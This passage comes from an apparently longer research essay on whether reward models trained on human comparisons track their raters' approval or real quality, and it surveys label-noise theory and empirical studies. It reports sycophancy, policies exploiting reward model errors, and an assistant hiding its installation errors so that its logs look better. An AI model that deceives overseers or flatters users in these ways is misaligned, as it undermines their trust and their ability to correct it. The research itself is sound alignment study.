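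Tyre's main objection is that early in training an AI has no detailed picture of the rating process, so the ratings would instil simpler tendencies, such as not hurting people, and some of these might last. Wentworth answers that a generally intelligent system is general because it plans with a model of the world, and that such planning leaves less room for fixed habits. Tyre isn't sure, because GPT-4 seemed to him fairly general, yet more like a pile of overlapping rules of thumb than a system that plans this way.

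Wentworth's distinction between having a concept and aiming at it applies to an AI that acts. With a reward model in the picture, there are three separate claims:

- The reward model has a concept of quality, in that its internal activity carries information about whether an answer is correct.
- The reward model scores by that concept, so that the reward changes when the information changes.
- The policy trained on those scores pursues quality.

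Even if a reward model's network represents the correct answer, its score may not depend on it, and the policy may not learn to aim at correctness. For example, the network may contain the fact that Curie's 1903 prize was for physics while its scalar head responds only to the prose. If the head does respond to correctness, a policy trained on easy questions might still learn only the careful tone that usually accompanied correct answers. A policy might also come to aim at correctness even though the reward model measured approval, if the two always coincided during the policy's training.

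The dispute about what a reward model tracks concerns the second claim, but people often argue for that claim with evidence about one of the others. Evidence that a language model knows the date of Curie's chemistry prize supports only the first. Turner's objection and most of Wentworth's argument concern the third. A reward model that only assigns scores receives no reward for them and need not have goals, so the reasons for expecting a planner to chase ratings don't apply to it directly. But the loss still pushes it toward matching the ratings wherever the training data contain conflict cases.

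Wentworth also argues that approval itself can be interpreted in several ways. An AI might take the rating process to be the verdict of a hypothetical person looking at snapshots of the world, the behaviour of the actual raters in their building, or the database entry that records a thumbs up. These all match in training but differ later. A milder version of this ambiguity applies to reward models, since the same labels fit the opinion of a typical reader, the opinion of the particular contractors the developer hired, and the record of their clicks, including mistaken ones. A new pair of outputs has no label yet, so any reward model that predicts approval on it has already gone beyond the record to something that explains the record, and quality could also be part of that explanation.

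### How much follows from the way reward models are built

People sometimes say that a reward model predicts approval "by construction". This would be true in an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons covering every kind of output, a network able to fit any pattern of scores, and training that reached the lowest possible loss. The scores would then follow approval as closely as the Bradley–Terry formula allows, whatever the network computed internally. A biased estimate of quality would need biases so numerous and precise that its scores matched those of a perfect rater simulation, including the scores for outputs that offer bribes.

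Real reward models fall far short of that ideal, most of all on the strange outputs a policy learns to produce when trained against them. On those outputs, the argument from construction can't rule out that the score tracks quality better than the raters do, or that it tracks nothing anyone cares about.

Asking raters to judge truthfulness does not ensure that the reward model tracks it, because the loss compares the model's scores only with the raters' choices. The loss does not correct the model for sharing the raters' mistakes, so a developer who believes that the model avoids those mistakes needs evidence from outside the training objective. That evidence is most needed for mistakes that raters make often and in recognisable circumstances, because the data then contain many examples and a feature from which the network can learn to predict the mistake.

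## When do rater errors average out, and when are they learned?

Raters misclick, skim and get tired. Mistakes like these mostly average out when a reward model trains on many comparisons. The mistakes that remain, however much data there is, are those that follow a pattern the network can detect in the text.

### Random flips

Suppose 90% of raters prefer output A to output B, but each has a 20% chance of recording the opposite of what they think. Votes for A come from raters who prefer A and record it correctly, and from raters who prefer B and record the wrong preference, so A's share of the recorded votes is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The fitted gap in reward shrinks from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, but A still has the higher reward.

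In general, if raters flip their answers with probability f, a true share p becomes a recorded share of

f + (1 − 2f)p

If each judgment is flipped at random with probability f, an even split stays even, and a majority stays a majority as long as f is below one half. With enough comparisons, then, random flips can't reverse the order of two outputs. Suppose 74% of the recorded judgments favor one output. A developer who knew that f was 0.2 could calculate that 90% favored it before the flips, since (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9.

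Flipped labels do shrink the gaps between scores. Even a unanimous preference is recorded as 80%, so no fitted gap can exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. An answer with a fatal drug dose, which every rater rejects, ends up only slightly further behind its rival than an answer that 90% reject for being clumsy. Flips may also be more common on some material. If raters skim long programs but read short letters carefully, the gap between a working program and a broken one shrinks more than the gap between a good letter and a bad one. The scores still rank both pairs correctly, but a policy trained on them gains less reward from fixing its code than it should.

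### A mistake that most raters share

Suppose the more attractive of two outputs contains a hidden mistake. Thirty percent of raters spot it and always choose the correct output. Of the 70% who miss it, 80% prefer the attractive one. The wrong output therefore gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the votes, and the reward model that best fits these votes scores it 0.24 higher than the correct one.

Adding more raters makes this worse. If 11 people vote, the majority picks the wrong output about 66% of the time. With 101 people it does so about 89% of the time, and with 1,001 almost always. Better checking would help. If 40% of raters spotted the mistake instead of 30%, only 48% would choose the wrong output, and a large enough panel would reliably choose the right one. The same is true whenever more than 37.5% of raters spot the mistake.

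Most pairs get only one vote, so the reward model has to pool votes across pairs that have something in common. If the data contain many attractive answers with hidden mistakes, the model can learn that such answers tend to win. Accidental clicks don't correlate with anything in the text, so it can't learn to predict them.

An error counts as random only relative to the information the reward model is given. A rater who always picks the output on the left is consistent, but if the developer shuffles the outputs and the reward model isn't given their positions, the habit has the same effect as tossing a coin. Conversely, mistakes that look random to the developer may correlate with some feature of the writing that nobody thought to check.

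### Why pooling works, and what it needs

The idea that many fallible judgments can add up to a reliable one goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Dietrich and List (2004) give a modern statement in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. The theorem assumes that each juror has the same chance, above one half, of voting for the truth, and that the votes are independent given the truth. This independence means that someone who already knew whether the defendant was guilty would learn nothing about one juror's vote from another's. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a jury of 11 and about 98% of the time in a jury of 101.

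The hidden mistake breaks the competence condition because a rater drawn at random has only a 44% chance of choosing correctly. When that chance is below one half, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and the probability of error approaches 1.

Dietrich and List are more interested in independence. They imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, where it misleads everyone who considers it. If you know a defendant is guilty and hear that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, you will suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. The votes are therefore dependent given the truth, even though they are independent given the evidence. Dietrich and List prove that in this case, as the jury grows, the majority's reliability approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, even if every juror interprets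 evidence better than chance. If the evidence points the wrong way in one case out of ten, no jury, however large, is right more than 90% of the time. In earlier models, where jurors influenced one another, the majority's reliability still approached 100% as long as the votes weren't too highly correlated.

Raters usually all read the same two outputs, so prose that makes a wrong date look right to one of them will make it look right to most. If each rater looked the date up in a different source, their errors would be closer to independent, as Condorcet's jury theorem assumes.

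One can put a number on how much a panel loses by sharing its errors. The formula, which *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) applies to panels of AI judges, is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 amount to two independent votes, and adding more judges of the same sort could never raise the figure above 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best AI judge on its own did better than the panel, because the majority vote diluted its judgment with votes that repeated one another.

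The formula measures redundancy but not competence, so a panel with a hundred effective votes could still converge on the wrong answer. An average can also hide the cases that matter most. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* argues that the effective-votes approach can miss a small, identifiable set of questions where another source of evidence would be valuable. Conflict cases may well be such a set.

### Twenty noisy labels for every clean one

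In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia cites image experiments with far worse labels than these. She asks why biased ratings should lead to disaster if a network can learn to read digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training image appeared once with its correct label and many more times with labels drawn at random from the ten digits, some of which were correct by chance. With a hundred random labels per image, about 11% of all labels were right, compared with 10% if every label had been random. The best network still classified 91% of the test images correctly.

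Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the noise cancels because each training step averages the adjustments from a batch of examples. Random labels pull the network towards all ten digits about equally, while correct labels pull it towards the right one, so a weak signal remains. Noisier labels require more data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy ones for each (roughly 22,000 examples in total), and about 10,000 when there were fifty (roughly 510,000).

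The researchers then kept twenty noisy labels per clean one but made some wrong digits more common than others, such as those a network most easily confuses with the right one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one.

In reply to Simplicia, Wentworth argued that this condition explains the result. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the favoured wrong digit became as common as the right one, and he would expect it to fall to nearly zero once the wrong digit was more common. If someone relabels a fifth of the 1s as 7s, on his account, the network learns to give "7" a probability of about 20% for each image of a 1, but the test counts only its top answer, which is still "1". Yudkowsky's argument about systematic errors concerns cases where the wrong label is the one raters choose most often, and the experiment included no such cases. Wentworth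 added that he didn't think the experiment was very relevant in either direction.

A critic replied that frequently mislabelling one digit as another is a regular, easily described error, which should do harm if Yudkowsky is right, but it did very little. The critic also pointed out that accuracy in some of the tests fell faster than Wentworth's explanation predicts, given that the correct label stayed the most common throughout. A shortage of data may explain that. Wentworth still seems right on the main point, because an experiment in which the correct label is always the most common can't show what happens when a wrong label is more common.

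Rater errors also do more damage in comparisons than in digit labeling. Errors about a digit can spread over nine wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most common label with only 11% of the labels. In a comparison, every error goes to the only other option. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) derives the limit for noise spread evenly over the wrong answers. With K possible answers and unlimited data, certain networks can learn the best possible classifier as long as the share of wrong labels stays below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the limit is 90%, just above the 89% in the noisiest MNIST test. For a comparison between two outputs the limit is 50%, and the 56% who miss the hidden mistake exceed it.

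Rater errors also differ from the noise that Rolnick and colleagues added. That noise could depend on the digit but never on the particular image, whereas raters get a pair wrong because of what is in the outputs. The researchers also assumed that no adversary chooses the errors, which is reasonable for labels collected from the web but less so for new comparisons of outputs from a policy already trained for approval.

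### Separating what people want from how they err

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no method, however clever, can work out from behaviour alone what standard raters were aiming at and where they missed it, even given everything they choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). They assume the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that haven't come up, so more data can't help. They then show that every possible R is compatible with π, because there is a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

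For example, raters who choose the well-written but wrong answer about Marie Curie may want correct answers but be misled by good prose. They may instead want good prose and be choosing it successfully, or even want the worst answer every time and consistently fail to identify it. Each explanation fits all their choices, given a matching assumption about their errors.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest story. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Any such program must be able to generate π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π itself. But starting from π, a few extra instructions are enough to produce some absurd explanations:

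- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and fails perfectly.

These explanations are all close to the shortest possible. Simplicity doesn't even favour a sensible account of someone's values over its exact opposite, because reversing the sign of both the values and the planner that turns them into actions leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes almost no extra code.

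The result on simplicity assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. One could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. The result also puts no limits on what a planner may look like. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. Part of their argument is that human biases are intricate, and a true account of someone's planner would have to include them. In one study, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

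They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which the observer can't get from observation. Ordinary reward models already contain one. The Bradley–Terry formula treats choices as noisy attempts to get more of whatever the score measures, so any consistent pattern in the choices counts as something raters want. On that assumption, the raters in the Curie example want graceful prose, but a different assumption would give a different answer from the same data.

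This theorem is less of an obstacle for matters of fact, such as the date of Curie's prize, than for the tone of a condolence letter, where the standard depends on what people want. Developers also have information beyond the raters' choices, since they wrote the instructions and can ask raters to explain their reasons. Using that information still requires assuming that raters meant to follow the instructions and mostly know their own reasons.

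### Raters who see only part of what happened

An error is more likely to be correctable if its cause can be described exactly. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts from video clips. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More raters wouldn't have helped, because they would all have seen the same camera view. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

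Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this into a general theory. Let G(s) be the real value of a sequence of events s. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a video or a log, and gives each possible sequence a probability B(s|o). The rater then judges o by its expected value under those beliefs:

perceived value of o = Σ B(s|o) G(s), summed over all the sequences s

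If each sequence of events always produces the same observation, a standard reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns how good each sequence looks to raters, up to a constant.

One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. When the log doesn't mention a package, the rater must guess whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater considers hiding unlikely, the missing entry looks fairly harmless, and training favours an assistant that hides its failures. The researchers call this *deceptive inflation*. If the rater is too suspicious, the assistant instead fills the log with detail that the rater would rather not read, to prove that the installation worked. They call this *overjustification*. They prove that, under the same condition on observations, a policy that looks best to the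 rater but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look best.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies including the rater's beliefs in training as a remedy. In its robot hand example, if we know the viewer believed the robot had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that grasping is good, so grasping should get the credit. An ordinary reward model has to predict the rater's choice directly from its score. In the belief-aware version, the network assigns values to what really happened, and the loss function uses B to convert these into perceived values. Only the perceived values have to match the choices, so the network can fit every mistaken choice without scoring the mistake highly.

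Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations with an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training did not find the best policy in any of them. The belief-aware version found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

In the remaining case, the data were not enough to determine the rater's values. A log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. Suppose the rater considers both equally likely. If each is worth 4, the log has a perceived value of 4. If success with error messages off is worth 10 and success with them on is worth −2, the perceived value is still 4, and the rater makes exactly the same choices. A reward model that learned the second pair of values would teach the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect description of the rater's beliefs.

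More generally, we can't detect a change in the values from raters' choices if it cancels out under every belief they form. The ambiguity disappears if their beliefs vary enough. Suppose the rater saw another log and was 90% sure that the assistant had switched off error messages. The log's perceived value would be 4 under the first set of values and 8.8 under the second, so we could distinguish the two sets using comparisons that involve this log. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

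In practice, nobody can write down B for a real task, because people don't form probabilities over everything that might have happened on a computer. Lang and Forré replace these probabilities with beliefs about features, such as whether the ball was grasped or whether a proof is correct. They suggest adapting foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, to represent what a rater believes. So far this is a theoretical proposal.

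### Assumptions that would make quality recoverable

The least demanding assumption under which rater errors average out is that raters are right more often than wrong about every kind of output the reward model can recognise. With enough data, the model could then rank outputs correctly without any information about how raters err. The assumption is plausible for spelling mistakes and broken sentences. It fails for hidden mistakes, and a developer can't tell where it fails without already knowing some of the correct answers.

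Knowing some of the answers can help a lot, however. In the example of the hidden mistake, 30% of the raters were always right. A developer who included a few pairs with known answers could identify those raters and rely on them elsewhere. This would recover quality if raters who are careful on the test pairs are also careful on the rest. That is another assumption, but the developer can partly check it. The belief-aware method is more demanding because it needs a good account of what raters believe and enough variety in those beliefs to remove the ambiguity.

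We could also assume that raters apply one standard throughout, although the labels fit equally well with raters who only mind errors they notice. Raters reject an answer when a wrong date is obvious. If they also want obscure dates to be correct, then approving an answer with a wrong one is a mistake, and a learner should apply the standard from the obvious cases and disregard the votes in the obscure ones.

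Pretraining may give a language model some of the missing normative assumptions, along with facts and a knowledge of how people misjudge things. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge one another's preferences and irrationality and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Ordinary text is full of those judgments, in corrections, apologies and reviews by disappointed customers. Learning from them doesn't contradict the theorem, because treating "I was wrong to buy it" as a reliable report of what someone wanted is itself an assumption. But a reward model might start with that assumption instead of deriving it from comparisons, which could partly explain why some networks become more accurate than the supervisors who labelled their data.

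A network that had learned how raters go wrong could correct for their mistakes if it were trained with a loss like the one Lang and colleagues propose. The ordinary loss still favours reproducing those mistakes.

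## Do trained reward models reproduce their raters' mistakes?

Reward models reproduce some of their raters' mistakes and also make their own. We would expect the copied mistakes if a reward model can only predict approval. But if a reward model gives the higher score to an answer its raters would reject, it has failed to predict their approval.

To test whether a reward model reproduces its raters' mistakes, researchers need the raters' choices, the model's scores and an independent check on which output is better, all for the same outputs. Few studies have all three, and most ask new people instead of the raters who supplied the training data.

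### What raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had one group of crowdworkers score outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. A second group marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake or needless repetition. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered scores, and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered them the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered them much less, so an output that got its facts wrong could outscore one that declined to answer.

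This might just reflect what the crowdworkers cared about, but they also overlooked errors. In a second experiment, language models answered in an assertive or a cautious tone, and the researchers checked a sample of the outputs. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for assertive outputs. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks aren't unbiased either, but it is hard to see why their errors would vary with tone in this way.

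A network can easily detect a confident tone, so it could learn to predict these mistakes. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training passes raters' preference for this tone on to the model. Llama 2 13B, which its developer had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models they tested at the same level of rated quality. Because this is only one model, the result doesn't show that RLHF caused the difference.

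### Agreeing with the user

The best-known mistake that reward models may copy from their raters is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant, with *best-of-N sampling*, in which a policy writes N outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N means more optimisation, and two forms of sycophancy became more common as N increased. The paper also found that people and reward models both sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to one that corrected it. This shared preference suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reward model learned it from its raters.

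Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what the comparison data must look like for this to happen. Take a prompt in which the user says something false, and pair answers that agree with answers that correct the user. If p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a pair, the condition depends on

B = the average of ln [p / (1 − p)] over these pairs

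They prove that if the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula and data are unlimited, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when B is positive. If the formula fits only approximately, B has to exceed a margin that depends on how far the preferences depart from the formula.

B can be negative even if raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, and each of those pairs contributes 0.41. In the tenth pair, the agreeing answer is so dangerous that only 1% of raters prefer it, which contributes −4.60. The average is then −0.09, so the reward model would favour correction on average.

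When the reward favours agreement, optimisation can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the policy. With the KL penalty described earlier, the ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one in every pair, all agreeing answers score alike, and all correcting answers score alike. The reward gap between the two kinds of answer is then 0.41. If the policy agreed 10% of the time before training and β is 0.1, it will agree about 86% of the time afterwards, even though the reward model predicted approval perfectly.

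Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling made the chosen answers more sycophantic as N grew, and on the rest it made them less so. These measurements predict the effect of optimisation, but they don't show where the preference came from, because the reward models' raters never judged these answers.

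Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked for the source in the comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used an AI grader to measure how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a test sample, the grader matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

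| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. Chatbot Arena is a clear exception on invalid moral claims. Its users vote on answers to their own prompts, so the exception fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't properly test the conjecture.

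These figures describe raters' labels, not the reward models trained on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that raters could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a reward model that agreement is good in general. The model would then favour agreement even where the raters would have preferred a correction.

### When reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for this kind of overreach with five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one feature while changing as little else as possible. It then rewrote the results to remove that feature, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

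The reward models' preferences conflicted with those of the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. Conflict was rarest for lists, at about 15%, and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated positively with the reward models' preferences (+0.36 on average) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons whose labels Bharadwaj and colleagues treat as human choices. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer used it, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list. A small advantage for jargon in the data seems to have become a strong preference in the reward models.

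But some of the conflict could occur even if a reward model predicted approval perfectly. Suppose that in every pair, 54.4% of raters prefer the answer with jargon. A perfect predictor would score that answer 0.18 higher, so it would always rank it first. But a majority of three raters would choose the plain answer about 43% of the time by chance. A conflict rate near 40% is therefore weak evidence on its own when raters are closely divided. Rates above 50% are stronger evidence, because a coin toss would match the majority at least as well.

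Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the features. Average conflict fell to 32.5%, with drops of 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. For flattery, conflict rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already favoured flattering answers less often than people did. If anything, the original models erred by undervaluing flattery, the opposite of what the sycophancy story predicts.

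That study used newly recruited judges, whereas *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared a small open reward model with the labels in its own training data, the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. The model ranked 57% of the pairs as the raters had before it was trained on them, and 74% afterwards. In the other 26%, the trained model scored the rejected output higher. On 8% of all pairs, the model agreed with the rater before training but not after.

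Much of the 26% that Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance" may be ordinary disagreement between raters, which was about as common among OpenAI's contractors. Even a reward model that always predicted the majority view would disagree with many individual labels. The comparison with OpenAI's contractors is rough because the raters and outputs were different.

Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, label the outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels showed no difference in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the rater on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked as the rater did both before and after training. On pairs that the reward model had ranked the other way both times, it agreed with the rater only 34% of the time. The raters may have made mistakes on some of these pairs that the reward model didn't learn. But the two AI systems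 could also share a bias.

### Preferences from before the comparisons

Some of a reward model's preferences seem to come from the language model it was built on. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every possible answer one *token* long, where a token is a word or fragment of text that the model handles as a unit. This meant about 128,000 or 256,000 answers, depending on the model, and let them find the true highest and lowest scores.

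Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and did so in all ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing. Positive words are also more common in English. After Christian and colleagues controlled for that, the effect remained in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Raters have no obvious reason to favour a word for being common, but during pretraining a language model learns which words are common. The researchers suspect that this knowledge affects the reward.

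They also compared the reward models with a website where volunteers rank things and ideas. The models' agreement with the volunteers averaged 0.29, and their agreement with one another averaged 0.55, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th of some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it around 6,600th. Training against harmful outputs may have led the models to penalise even harmless mentions of the group. The volunteers are neither a representative sample nor the reward models' raters, so the low agreement with them doesn't by itself show that the models fail to predict approval.

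A sequel, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), avoids this difficulty by comparing reward models trained on the same choices. Those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom. The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

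The researchers then trained their own reward models on both, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap was widest at the start. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more, but that many did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. Another developer's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

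If two reward models trained on the same choices rank the same answers differently, at least one must be wrong about what the raters would prefer. However, one-word answers about the greatest thing ever are unlike most of the training data and largely a matter of taste. The result shows that pretraining helps determine the score where the comparisons don't settle it, but not that it makes the score more accurate.

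Researchers found these biases by deciding in advance what to measure. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had language models propose features that might raise the reward, test them on rewritten answers and vary the most promising ones. The goal was to find features that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, preferred and an AI judge did not. Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 passed.

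One change that raised the reward was putting three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search started from spelling errors, which lowered the reward, and moved through repeated words to extra spacing. In a follow-up test on questions about made-up events, adding specific false details raised the reward by an average of 2.52, while the judge preferred the falsified answers only about 16% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 would mean that 93% of raters preferred the false details. Perhaps many raters would prefer them if they didn't check the facts. Raters seem much less likely to have wanted triple spaces, but Wang and colleagues did not survey raters about this.

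### What optimisation brings out

A policy trained against a reward model tends to exploit such errors, even those rare in ordinary outputs. Suppose one output in a thousand has a defect that makes the reward model score it above all the others. Best-of-10 sampling selects a defective output about 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 does so about 63% of the time. Researchers call the resulting decline in real quality *over-optimisation*.

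The 2020 summarisation work found the typical pattern, in which raters' opinion of the summaries rose with a little optimisation against the reward model and fell with more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton later studied this pattern by replacing the human raters with a large reward model whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. Because the large model's scores were correct by definition, the decline came entirely from the smaller models' failure to reproduce its judgments.

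If a policy exploits a mistake that the reward model shares with its raters, approval keeps rising and only an independent check reveals the problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long stories, both with known answers. For the stories, a policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. After the policy was trained against a reward model based on general human preferences, people approved of its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. When the reward model was instead trained on people's judgments of such arguments, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

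In the programming half of the study, people accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often after the model was trained. But the reward came from the two simplest unit tests for each problem, which Wen and colleagues chose to imitate how their participants checked code. The result shows how a policy can exploit shallow checks, but it is little evidence of what a reward model learns from raters.

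Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the story experiment and found that the reward models saw the question, the answers and the argument, but never the story. The policy saw only the beginning of the story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have checked whether its answers were correct. According to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, the original team defended these limits as part of a realistic simulation of human evaluation, but the original paper had not mentioned them.

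Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. Access to the full story made a large difference, since accuracy was much lower when they kept the other changes but cut the stories short. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the study with people.

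The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that RLHF ordinarily teaches models to mislead. The rerun suggests that a reward model trained on general preferences can push a policy towards correct answers when the reward model has the information to check them. The rerun doesn't show that the reward model was more accurate than its raters, who might have recognised the same answers as correct if they had read the stories.

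### Copied, exaggerated and inherited errors

We can sort these errors by where they come from.

| Source | Likely example | Would the raters make the same error? | Does it support the claim that reward models track approval by construction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from raters | Preferring a confident answer with a false detail | Yes | Yes |
| Exaggerated from a correlation in the data | Preferring jargon that adds nothing | Less often | No, although the raters' choices supplied the correlation |
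| Inherited from pretraining | Preferring a word because it is common | Not for that reason | No |

These are only likely examples of reproduced mistakes, because the same behaviour can have different causes. A reward model might favour agreement because its raters preferred it even when users were wrong, because agreement usually accompanied good answers, or because the underlying language model already tended to agree. To distinguish these causes, a developer could show the same pairs to the original raters, retrain on data in which agreement and answer quality are uncorrelated, and train another base model on the same comparisons. No study described here does all of this for any single error. For example, nobody has established whether the preference for triple spaces is exaggerated or inherited.

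Copied errors support the by-construction argument, but they are as consistent with a reward model that makes biased estimates of quality as with one that simulates its raters. Exaggerated errors fit biased estimation better. The reward model in the summarisation work favoured long summaries more than its raters did, which a good simulation of those raters would not have done.

Existing reward models make systematic errors. Their scores keep rising with length, jargon or word frequency in cases where approval does not, which means that they partly track those features instead of approval. A defender of the by-construction argument could reply that a bad prediction of approval is still a prediction of approval, and that more data would presumably improve it. Additional comparisons did narrow the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models. The reply is a reasonable account of what the training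 pushes towards, but not of everything that existing models track.

None of those features is quality, so a reward model can depart from its raters' approval without getting closer to the truth. On some HH-RLHF pairs, the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo both disagreed with the rater. Some of these may be conflict cases that the reward model got right, but Revel and colleagues had no independent standard for deciding who was right.

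## Can a reward model judge better than the raters who trained it?

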